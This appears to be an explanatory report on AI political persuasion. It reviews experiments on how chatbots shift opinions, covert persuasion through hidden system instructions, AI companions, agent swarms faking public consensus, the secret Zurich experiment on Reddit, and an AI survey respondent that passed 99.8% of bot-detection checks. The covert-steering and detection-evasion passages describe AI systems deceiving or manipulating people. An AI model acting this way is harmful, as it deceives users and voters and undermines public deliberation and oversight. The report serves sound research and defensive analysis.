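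Chen and colleagues compared AI with campaign advertising more directly, in two 2025 experiments with 19,145 participants in total. They measured the share of people who ended up supporting the position being argued for. On college fees for immigrants without legal status, AI raised that share by 20.3 percentage points and a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, AI raised it by 13.6 points. The researchers estimated the effect of a video at 5.9 points, adapting the figure from an earlier experiment because a technical fault had blanked their own video. In the second experiment, which used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 at 11.8.

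This comparison is between a back-and-forth conversation, in which the AI typically wrote more than 600 words, and a video of 30 to 60 seconds. It is a fair comparison of what a campaign could offer a voter, but it doesn't show that AI persuades more per minute of attention.

The video moved 13.5% of viewers, yet Vargiu and Nai give less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choices. Part of the gap exists because policy views are easier to change than votes. Much of the rest is probably because people in the survey are paid to watch and answer straight away. Whatever inflates the video's measured effect in such a survey is likely to inflate AI's as well.

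### How long the effects last

Three follow-ups give a rough idea of how long the effects last. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, and in the election study about a third did. The longest follow-up was for the contest with experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the same policies again, five to ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, leaving AI with a lead of 1.5 points.

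AI's persuasive effect fades unevenly. If about 40% of it survived each month, almost none would be left after ten months, but 14% remained. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different experiments with different models, but it suggests that most of the change disappears within weeks and a small part lasts for a long time. The lasting part also makes it less likely that participants were only being polite to the researchers, since few people would keep that up for ten months.

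For a collective decision, the relevant effect is thirteen points if the conversation takes place the evening before a vote, but closer to two if the process runs for most of a year and people hear other voices in between. Nobody knows yet what happens when the conversations are repeated. Weekly conversations with an AI might keep renewing an effect that would otherwise fade, or the later ones might add very little.

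### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects from electoral reform to the treatment of pigs. A conversation with the AI lasting about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers had told the AI to hide that it was trying to persuade, which fails the test of transparent goals that separates rational persuasion from manipulation, whatever the merits of the petitions.

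The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was almost zero across 15 combinations of model and instruction. In the second, arguing with facts about the issue changed opinions more than most other approaches did, but it increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. The best approach for signatures, which let the AI mix techniques such as emotional appeals and step-by-step commitments, increased them by 23.7 points.

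With so few combinations, and so little difference between the best and the worst, a real connection could have gone unnoticed. But there is good reason to expect a weak connection, because opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Campaign workers have long treated persuading opponents and mobilising sympathisers as separate jobs. An AI can apparently do both, but a study that measures only opinions will miss the mobilisation.

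The last of the four experiments with experts also measured behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, and got larger sums from those who gave. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on donations.

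Giving a pound or signing a petition is a much smaller commitment than voting or spending a day protesting. But the fading of persuasive effects is less reassuring for actions than for opinions, because a petition keeps its signatures and an election result stands even after the people who signed or voted have lost interest.

### Will better models keep gaining?

The measured persuasiveness of AI systems rose steeply from 2023 to 2026. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, says they went from matching ordinary people to beating the best available experts in about two years. Some of that gain came from better models and some from better experiments, because the older studies often tested one-off messages, which are much less persuasive than conversation.

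Larger models have been only slightly more persuasive, if at all. In the *Science* study, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2. Among the commercial models, size made no reliable difference, and GPT-4o was more persuasive than two models that were probably much larger. AI's effect was also between about 13 and 14 points in each of the three opinion experiments with experts, which ran from October 2025 into 2026, while AI improved greatly at mathematics and programming.

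In text conversations, AI has probably already gained most of the advantage it can get from making more claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI about 4 points. If the relationship stays logarithmic, as it was across the groups in that study, another 4 points would take well over 100 claims in a single conversation. The AI already wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes roughly eight minutes to read. Three times as much text would take about 24 minutes to read, and the conversations lasted 14.

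Further gains would have to come from choosing better arguments, or from something these experiments don't measure, such as a long relationship with the user. Systems that draft several replies and send the best one are more persuasive, but so far only by a point or two. On current evidence, a reasonable guess for the early 2030s is that one conversation about a policy could move a willing participant by 15 to 20 points on average, and that an average of 40 is very unlikely. That guess deserves only moderate confidence. Linch argues that researchers understand AI's ability to persuade much less well than its ability in mathematics or hacking, and nobody has a good theory of what a much better argument would look like.

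How persuasive an AI is also depends on its audience. People who already agree with a message can't be moved much further. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling people a message came from an AI did not make it less persuasive, but giving them a reason to be suspicious may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they believed it was politically biased, so suspicion can weaken honest corrections as well as propaganda.

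The main limit on AI persuasion may be that people have to sit through the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open argument in a paid survey shifted people's views by about a third of a standard deviation, a large effect for this kind of research. Two months of arguments slipped into their everyday chats had almost no effect.

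## How much does this persuasion move people in ordinary life?

People in persuasion experiments read the AI's arguments because they are paid to. At home they can close the window, change the subject or never start the conversation. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps: a person first receives a message, meaning that it reaches them and they take it in, and then accepts or rejects it. Survey experiments guarantee that people receive the message, so they measure only how readily people accept it.

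People who follow politics closely receive the most political messages, but they are often the hardest to persuade because they have firm opinions and know the counterarguments. Many people with weaker opinions would be easier to persuade if they paid attention to those messages.

### Eight weeks with a partisan assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured both steps together in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026. They built a general-purpose assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, then emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. From the 4,423 who signed up, they chose 3,160 active users. After four weeks of getting used to the assistant, these people entered one of three groups at random:

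- 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- 1,106 people used the same assistant without the instruction.
- 632 people also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end had one overtly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The assistant had a hidden instruction to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or automation, and make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. Every participant earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

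The researchers chose basic income to give the assistant a good chance of persuading people. Few Americans have settled views on it, and it fits into everyday talk about money and work far more easily than abortion or immigration. AI developers might also want to promote it as a response to job losses caused by AI.

Even so, only a third of the stealth group had come across the subject after five weeks. For all three groups, the researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end of the eight weeks, 60% of the stealth group had seen basic income mentioned at least once.

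The stealth group moved 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations) in the direction the assistant argued, compared with 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations) after the single overt conversation. Velez and colleagues also treated answers to one question, about payments of $1,500 a month, as votes in an imaginary referendum. The assistant's side gained 1 percentage point from stealth persuasion and 21 from the overt conversation. The 1-point gain could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error also includes a gain of almost four points, enough to decide a close referendum.

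### Why the effect was ten times smaller

The fact that some people never heard the assigned argument explains only part of the gap between the hidden instruction's effect and the overt effect. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people who heard the argument because of the instruction, which is still only a fifth of the overt effect.

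Fading probably explains some of the rest. Among people whose conversations gave an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the same calculation gives 0.14. If these figures are right, the tenfold gap breaks down into a factor of two for people who never heard the argument, another factor of two for fading, and about 2.6 for everything else. Much of that last factor is probably because a passing remark persuades less than a full argument. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, against 212 in the overt one. The breakdown is rough, because people who discussed a suitable subject just before the survey may differ from everyone else.

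The models themselves were able to persuade people. In a separate survey, one conversation shifted views on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other. The researchers also tested a similar hidden instruction about social media, this time paying people to discuss that subject with the assistant. Views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This suggests that an undisclosed slant can work reasonably well once the user is talking about the relevant subject.

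Hearing the argument more often did not persuade people more. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings that person would give the assistant. The third of people with the most predicted openings heard the argument 1.9 times on average, compared with 0.8 times for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. This is weak evidence about heavy exposure, since the two groups differed by only about one short remark.

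The stealth group also rated the assistant as more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, by a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by a similar margin. But they trusted it just as much and did not use it less during the eight weeks, so the only evidence of a commercial penalty so far is what they said they would do.

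Velez and colleagues note that several features of their experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice: the issue was obscure, participants were earning money for using the assistant, and the researchers added prompts that created openings for persuasion. They expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also list features that may have made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade, and participants had used the assistant for only a month. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

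A company could drop the restraint, but people would then be more likely to notice. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and the episode made the news. The experiment is good evidence that one discreet instruction achieves little in two months, but much weaker evidence about what a developer could achieve by training a model to steer conversations over several years.

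### What campaigns already achieve

The small effect seems less surprising given the record of human campaigns. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election. A conversation on the doorstep is hard to miss, so much of this failure is presumably because voters hear the message but don't accept it. By the time of a general election, most voters know which party they prefer and have already heard the main arguments.

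They found two exceptions. Campaigns sometimes persuaded voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding people open to changing their minds. Contact long before election day also had an immediate effect, but it faded.

The first exception could matter more with AI. A 2017 brief by Kalla and Broockman describes how the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to find persuadable voters. In one state, this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition. A campaign that uses chatbots would still need people to reply, but it could run such experiments continuously and at little cost because the software already assigns the messages and records the replies.

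### The price of a persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of changing one person's view by chatbot and by video advertisement. In its surveys, each method raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points at first and by about 5 points a month later.

The researchers then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a political chatbot. They assumed that 5% of the people who talked to it would still hold the new view a month later, so the cost per persuaded voter is 20 times the cost per conversation.

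| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment offered | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the AI cost about five cents per conversation. Nearly all the remaining cost was for people's attention, so cheaper AI would hardly change these figures.

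Chen and colleagues estimated that the video advertisement would cost $100 per persuaded voter. They used a price of $50 per thousand viewings and assumed that the advertisement would have 1% of the effect on YouTube that it had in a survey, where people have to pay attention. That reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 viewings.

That 1% was the lowest of the estimates they collected from 12 academics and campaign professionals. The median was 14%, which would bring the cost of the advertisement down to about $7. The chatbot's figures include no discount, although the researchers thought people on the survey panel were more persuadable than those who came through Meta. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that people may have seen the AI as more neutral because it was part of a scientific study. The comparison therefore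 doesn't establish that chatbots are cheaper. Chen and colleagues later found that newer models beat advertisements in surveys, but this would cut the chatbot's $48 cost by perhaps a third, leaving it far above the advertisement's $7.

Reach was the larger obstacle. The chatbot conversation was far more persuasive than an ordinary advertisement, but almost everyone declined to have it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If all of the survey panel's roughly 110,000 active members in the United States took part, about 5,500 voters would be persuaded. Showing the Meta advertisement to half of all American adults would persuade about 57,000 voters, or one for every 2,300 people who saw it. That is slightly worse than the researchers' pessimistic figure for video.

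### Multiplying reach by effect

The two steps combine in a simple formula:

average shift = share of people reached × average effect that lasts among them

Hackenburg and colleagues measured an immediate effect of 12.9 points and a lasting effect of 1.9 points. The table applies both to three invented campaigns. The figures are shifts in agreement with a policy, not votes.

| Share of people reached | Shift months later (points) | Shift straight afterwards (points) |
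|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 1.1 | 7.7 |

Timing matters about as much as reach. A campaign that reaches 20% of the public just before a vote has more than twice the effect of one that reached 60% most of a year earlier. The long-term estimate of 1.9 points has a margin of error running from 0.4 to 3.3, so the shift at 60% reach could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2 points.

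This calculation counts people as reached only if they held a whole conversation, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. It excludes the 60% of the stealth group who saw a remark or two about basic income. If every American adult saw the Meta advertisement and responded at the same rate, the campaign would reach 0.9% of them and shift average opinion by about 0.02 points months later.

The formula should also use the effect among the people reached, which may be smaller than the average in a survey. Suppose half the public follows politics, and half of that group has the conversation and moves 1 point each. In the other half of the public, only 10% have the conversation, but they move 3 points each. Overall reach is 30%, and the average effect would be 2 points if everybody took part, so multiplying the two gives a shift of 0.6 points. The true shift is 0.4 points, because the campaign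 mostly reached the people who were hardest to move.

### Companions

AI companions might make people more receptive to persuasion by the 2030s. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a third of 2,028 British adults said they had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 4% did so daily, and most of the users turned to general-purpose assistants. Someone who chats with an AI every evening gives it far more chances to persuade them than someone who uses it to plan trips.

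The researchers had these adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make its replies warmer and more relationship-seeking, or colder and more formal. People who talked to the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. They also relied on the AI slightly more, by about 3 points, on a measure that included acting on its advice. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

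The main results concern attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, not changes in political opinions. One fairly close result is that after a month with a warm version of the AI, people were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. Daily contact with an AI is probably more likely to change opinions about AI than any other opinions, so the result may not carry over to taxes or immigration.

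Attachment may also form with assistants that nobody designed as companions. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 users of AI companions a new, generic chatbot, and by the third week the users saw it much as they saw their own companion. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, studied an assistant that argued against expert recommendations on everyday decisions. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to be persuaded, but neither a warm manner nor the use of personal context appeared to make it more persuasive by increasing trust.

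Companions therefore look like a plausible way to reach people, but there is little evidence so far that they make political arguments more convincing. They would also reach a narrow part of the electorate, since the British users were concentrated among younger adults and people who already used AI heavily.

### Repeated contact

A rough calculation shows how much repeated conversations could add. Suppose a conversation moves someone 12.9 points and 40% of the effect survives each month, close to the share Hackenburg and colleagues found in their earlier experiments. If every monthly conversation added as much as the first, the total after each one would approach 12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 21.5 points. If later conversations only restored what had faded, the total after each one would stay at 12.9. Either figure is many times larger than the lasting effect of a single conversation.

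This calculation may overstate the effect, because people may get bored or suspicious, or run out of new arguments to hear. The stealth experiment gives it little support. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over eight weeks, though most participants heard the argument too rarely for this to be a proper test.

Familiarity seems to grow with repetition. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used an AI that had access to their earlier sessions, some used one that had their answers to a long questionnaire, and some used one that had no information about them. How close people felt to the AI, and how useful and competent they thought it was, changed more because of the repeated sessions than because of the information it had about them. An ordinary assistant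 could therefore build this familiarity without collecting a political profile of its users. However, the study involved no attempt to change anyone's politics, and it lasted only five days.

Better evidence may come from *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 conversation turns that records the same people's reactions to persuasive AI over several sessions. A decisive test would randomly assign people to have either one overt conversation or one a month for a year, then compare their opinions several months after the last conversation. It would also have to record how many people kept coming back without being paid.

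### Voice

Voice could make long conversations more common, because talking takes less effort than typing and people can do it while driving or cooking. But voice alone would not bring politics into those conversations. The assistant in the stealth experiment had a hands-free voice mode, and 40% of the group still never heard about basic income.

Spoken conversations with AI can change people's opinions. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of them then talked aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes. When the AI held that feminism had not gone far enough, people moved about one point towards that view. When it held the opposite, they moved 0.4 points the other way. The researchers had told the model to maintain a position but had not told it to persuade anyone.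 When the model was given no position, people still moved 0.4 points towards "not far enough".

One point on this scale is roughly 10 points out of 100, which is similar to the effects of text conversations. But the experiment had no text group for comparison, covered one topic and used a model that OpenAI has since retired. It had no human persuaders either, so it can't show whether AI is still more persuasive than people in spoken conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) also reports persuasion by audio, but with only 24 people, who could read a transcript as they talked. AI seems to be about as persuasive by voice as by text, and there is no good evidence yet that voice makes it more persuasive.

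### Agents that start the conversation

An AI agent that starts political conversations itself would be the most direct way to reach more people. In the stealth experiment, the researchers took a limited step in this direction by adding the news story and suggested topics. In the two weeks before that change, about 32 people a week were hearing about basic income for the first time. At that pace, the assistant would have needed another 11 weeks to reach as many people as it did by the end. Users still had to decide whether to take up the suggestions, and an agent with access to someone's calendar, email and news could find many more occasions to speak.

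Starting a conversation is likely to put some people off, though. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain imagined a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. They reacted worse to an AI than to a human campaigner, and worse when the aim was to persuade them. People may react differently to a real message, especially if it comes from an assistant they already use every day.

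Annoying people once may also make them harder to reach again. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that people who came to see an AI as politically biased were 0.2 standard deviations less willing to let one challenge their opinions in the future. Their general trust in chatbots fell by half as much. An agent that raises politics too often could therefore lose its audience, which would matter more to a company that runs an assistant than to a campaign that only needs attention until election day.

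Campaigns and AI companies could measure how willing people are to discuss politics with an AI agent by tracking the share who are still talking five minutes after it raises a political subject. If that share rose from 1% to 10%, about ten times as many people would be persuaded, even if the AI's arguments got no better.

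## Could AI agents fake public opinion?

Persuading voters one conversation at a time takes a lot of work, because somebody has to get each voter to take part. But people also judge political questions by what others seem to think, which they can pick up from a glance at the replies under a post. An operator who filled those replies with posts from invented people might shift opinion without having to win any arguments. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes this scenario, in which an AI swarm creates a synthetic consensus.

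### From botnets to swarms

The older tool is the botnet, a set of fake accounts run by fixed scripts or paid staff. Botnets make a message visible by repeating it, but the repetition also exposes them, since hundreds of strangers rarely post the same thing at the same moment.

Operators still use fake accounts. In October 2026, a Russian state-backed operation called Doppelgänger targeted the American midterms and elections in Israel and France. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), an analysis by the security company Alethea, describes more than 50 invented personas posting on X in bursts timed to the second. Over 1,000 other accounts then quoted those posts an estimated 150,000 times in three days. By 10 October, X had suspended enough accounts to remove about three-quarters of the quotes.

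Schroeder and colleagues define a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time. The agents pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Because every agent writes differently, a search for copied text doesn't detect them. Agents can also stay in a community for months before they promote anything. One operator could run thousands of them and keep testing which messages work.

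### How a false majority is supposed to work

Suppose an operator of AI agents wants people to believe that a proposal has wide support. The agents express that support in several unconnected communities, matching each community's style, and like one another's posts. Readers see what looks like agreement among people who normally disagree, and take it as a sign of what their peers think. Some of them change their minds, or at least stop objecting. Others repeat the view to friends, and some of the apparent support becomes real.

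*AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* (Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst) describes the damage as a loss of independence among voices. A thousand fake accounts run by one operator are a single source, like the copied votes in the jury example.

The number of fake supporters needed to create a majority depends on how many real people comment. If *n* real people comment and a share *s* of them support the proposal, the operator needs more than *n*(1 − 2*s*) fake supporters. In a planning dispute with 20 real comments, six of them in favour, nine fake supporters would bring the total in favour to 15 out of 29. A national debate with two million real comments and the same split would require more than 800,000. Faking a majority is therefore cheapest on local, technical or obscure questions, where few people comment and few have a firm opinion to begin with.

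Schroeder and colleagues list several further harms:

- **Separate realities:** agents feed each community its own misleading version of events, which makes agreement between communities harder.
- **Contaminated AI:** operators flood the web with text so that future AI models learn from it. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network of websites, which has few human readers, appears to exist for this purpose.
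- **Harassment:** thousands of personas abuse a journalist or politician until the target leaves public life.
- **Distrust:** people who suspect bots everywhere stop taking part, or dismiss real opponents as fake.
- **Concentration:** platforms and readers fall back on famous or verified accounts, and ordinary people lose their audience.
- **Turnout:** agents use what they learn about people to mobilise some voters and discourage others.
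- **Emergency rule:** coordinated doubts about courts or electoral commissions make it easier to postpone an election or reject its result.

They say these outcomes could happen under certain conditions, and note some opposing trends, such as people relying more on verified news outlets. Distrust is the most plausible outcome because it hardly requires a swarm. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined viral claims that strikes on a Russian company's data centres had silenced bots supporting the AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and Britain's Reform UK party, and found no notable decline in activity.

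### What the scenario assumes

The actors in this scenario are governments, parties or companies with a stake in a decision, and the channel is any place where people or officials look to see what the public thinks. For the scenario to work, four things must be true:

- AI agents can pass as people.
- Platforms fail to notice that the accounts are coordinated.
- People change their views, or what they are willing to say, when they see an apparent majority.
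- Operators can afford to keep it going.

The evidence for these assumptions varies a lot in strength, and the third, on which everything else depends, has had the least direct testing.

### The covert test on Reddit

The best-known field test of whether AI can pass as human caused a scandal. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view.

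The team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers 478 posts. When the AI saw only the post, 17% of its comments earned a delta. This rose to 18% when it also had guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so personalising made hardly any difference. A model trained on comments that had won deltas got 9%, and human commenters got 3%.

That comparison with humans is shaky. The team had commented on 1,061 posts, but dropped more than half because they were later deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%, though that is a rate per comment rather than per post. Some of the accounts also claimed personal experiences that no AI can have, and a moving false story might win a delta when the argument alone would not. No one checked whether the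 changed views lasted.

The evidence that AI comments can pass as human is clearer. The team reports that no user ever raised the concern that AI had written the comments. However, a researcher read each comment before it was posted, and the forum's civility norms may have discouraged open accusations. But the AI systems used are now old, and newer ones write better.

Reddit's software was better than its users at detecting the experiment's accounts. Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit* reports that automated spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from others without telling the accounts' owners. Each account argued on its own, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether fake accounts acting together can persuade people.

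The researchers got these results by deceiving people who had never agreed to take part. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The team knew that the forum bans AI-written comments but posted them anyway, without asking the moderators first. Swissinfo reported that the team also inferred users' personal characteristics from their old posts, which may have broken data protection law.

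The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible, according to iAfrica. Afterwards the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but called the risks minimal and said the insights were important. It was only after Reddit's top lawyer raised the prospect of legal action that the university said the results would stay unpublished, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports.

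The claim of minimal risk looks wrong, even if no individual user suffered much. r/ChangeMyView was one of the few places online where strangers changed their minds in public, and the experiment gave them a reason to stop doing so. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose without that trust.

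### Have platforms caught the agents?

The campaigns closest to a swarm became public in September 2026. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that hundreds of agents had opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts, with minimal human involvement. The operators had built the agents on freely downloadable Chinese models, in most cases with the safeguards turned off. A fuller reprint, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), adds that officials and researchers traced the campaigns to the Iranian and Chinese states and two Israeli companies, and that people familiar with the campaigns called them crude.

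The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. They had nearly 80,000 followers and were active during the first half of the year, so even a crude network can apparently stay active for months.

One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, had less success. Its co-founder said that only about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts it bought had worked, and that the agents' comments were not very successful at boosting engagement, as The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports. The agents commented on Israel's coming election and posted both for and against the prime minister. IntelEye called the operation defensive research. Meta said it had found and removed most of the accounts, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026).

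Most influence operators are not yet using AI agents to fake public opinion. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by the American contractor Two Six Technologies, found that Russian and Chinese influence accounts on X halved their number of posts between 2024 and 2026. Each country had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts throughout, and neither was widely using AI agents to create new ones. The analysts suggest that the operators lack the skill, or that X's defences are good enough to stop them. Operators use AI much more often to produce material. VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* reports that the EU's diplomatic service examined 540 cases of foreign manipulation in 2025 and found that 27% involved AI, including AI-made text, audio or video.

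All of this evidence comes from operations that somebody caught, so it excludes any swarm that evaded detection. But the absence of a known success is no reason to assume a hidden one. The evidence does support the conclusions that platforms catch many of these networks, often late, and that agents had only begun to run whole campaigns by 2026. Detection will probably get harder, because it depends on spotting accounts that behave too similarly, and agents can learn to behave differently.

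### Do people follow a crowd that isn't there?

Social psychologists have used fake groups to study conformity since the 1950s, when Solomon Asch asked participants to compare the lengths of lines in a room full of actors. When all the actors gave the same obviously wrong answer, participants went along with it about a third of the time. They conformed only about a quarter as often when one ally gave the right answer, and much less when they wrote their answers down in private.

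Even a single fake vote can affect how people rate a comment online. In a 2013 study in *Science*, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news-sharing site one fake "up" vote each. These comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average than comments left alone. Fake "down" votes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them.

Schroeder and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and others on how minorities overturn a convention. Groups first agreed on a name for a face in a photograph, then the researchers added members who insisted on a different name. The newcomers generally changed the group's choice once they made up about a quarter of its members, and failed when there were fewer.

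AI agents could make up a quarter of a neighbourhood group, but the experiment isn't a close match for politics. Participants earned money by matching each other's answers, so it made sense to switch, and nobody had cared about the original name. In politics, people care about issues such as abortion and taxes, and they gain nothing by agreeing with strangers. Ratings are a closer match because users of a real site were giving their real reactions, but they also gave up nothing by approving of a comment.

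These experiments make it likely that a synthetic consensus can change what people endorse in public and what they believe others think. They are weaker evidence that it changes votes. A ballot is private, like the written answers in Asch's experiment, and voters have friends and relatives who can support their dissent, as the honest ally did in that experiment. Deliberation is more vulnerable than voting because it depends on people being willing to speak. If opponents of a proposal wrongly believe they are alone and keep quiet, others won't hear their arguments, even if none of the opponents has changed sides.

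*We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation* (TechLetters, August 2026) describes AI agents that planned a campaign on a simulated social platform, carried it out and adjusted it according to measured results. This is evidence that agents can manage such an operation, but not that real people would be deceived by it. Nobody has yet run the most useful experiment, which would place coordinated AI agents in some real discussion groups of consenting participants and measure the participants' private opinions several weeks later.

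### What it costs

Cost is unlikely to stop a determined operator. A chatbot conversation already costs only a few cents to run, and a comment should cost less because it is shorter. There is also a commercial market for tools to run many accounts. Marcus and colleagues mention Doublespeed, a start-up backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which advertises a way to run thousands of social media accounts at once.

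Working accounts are probably the scarcer resource. If nine in ten purchased accounts fail, as IntelEye's did, each working one costs ten times the list price, and platforms can raise that cost by removing accounts sooner. A government or large industry could still easily afford it. Legal penalties haven't been decisive either. Doppelgänger came back despite American and EU sanctions and the seizure of its web domains.

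### Opinion polls

A fake crowd on social media has to attract an audience. An operator could avoid that problem by targeting opinion polls, which officials and journalists already use to gauge public opinion. Many pollsters now recruit respondents through online panels, whose members answer surveys for small payments.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent to test whether it could get past the usual checks. It received an invented identity for each survey, with an age, education, income and home state, and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless people. On one question, humans were supposed to type the number 17 and AI systems the first digits of pi. The AI respondent typed 17 every time. When a survey included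 tasks that almost no human could do, such as reciting the American constitution, it nearly always declined to try.

Westwood then told it to favour the Republicans, and support for the Republican candidate in an imagined 2028 presidential race rose from 38% to 97%. With the opposite instruction, support was 1%. The invented respondents still reported the party membership Westwood had assigned them, so a check on the sample's political balance would have shown nothing unusual.

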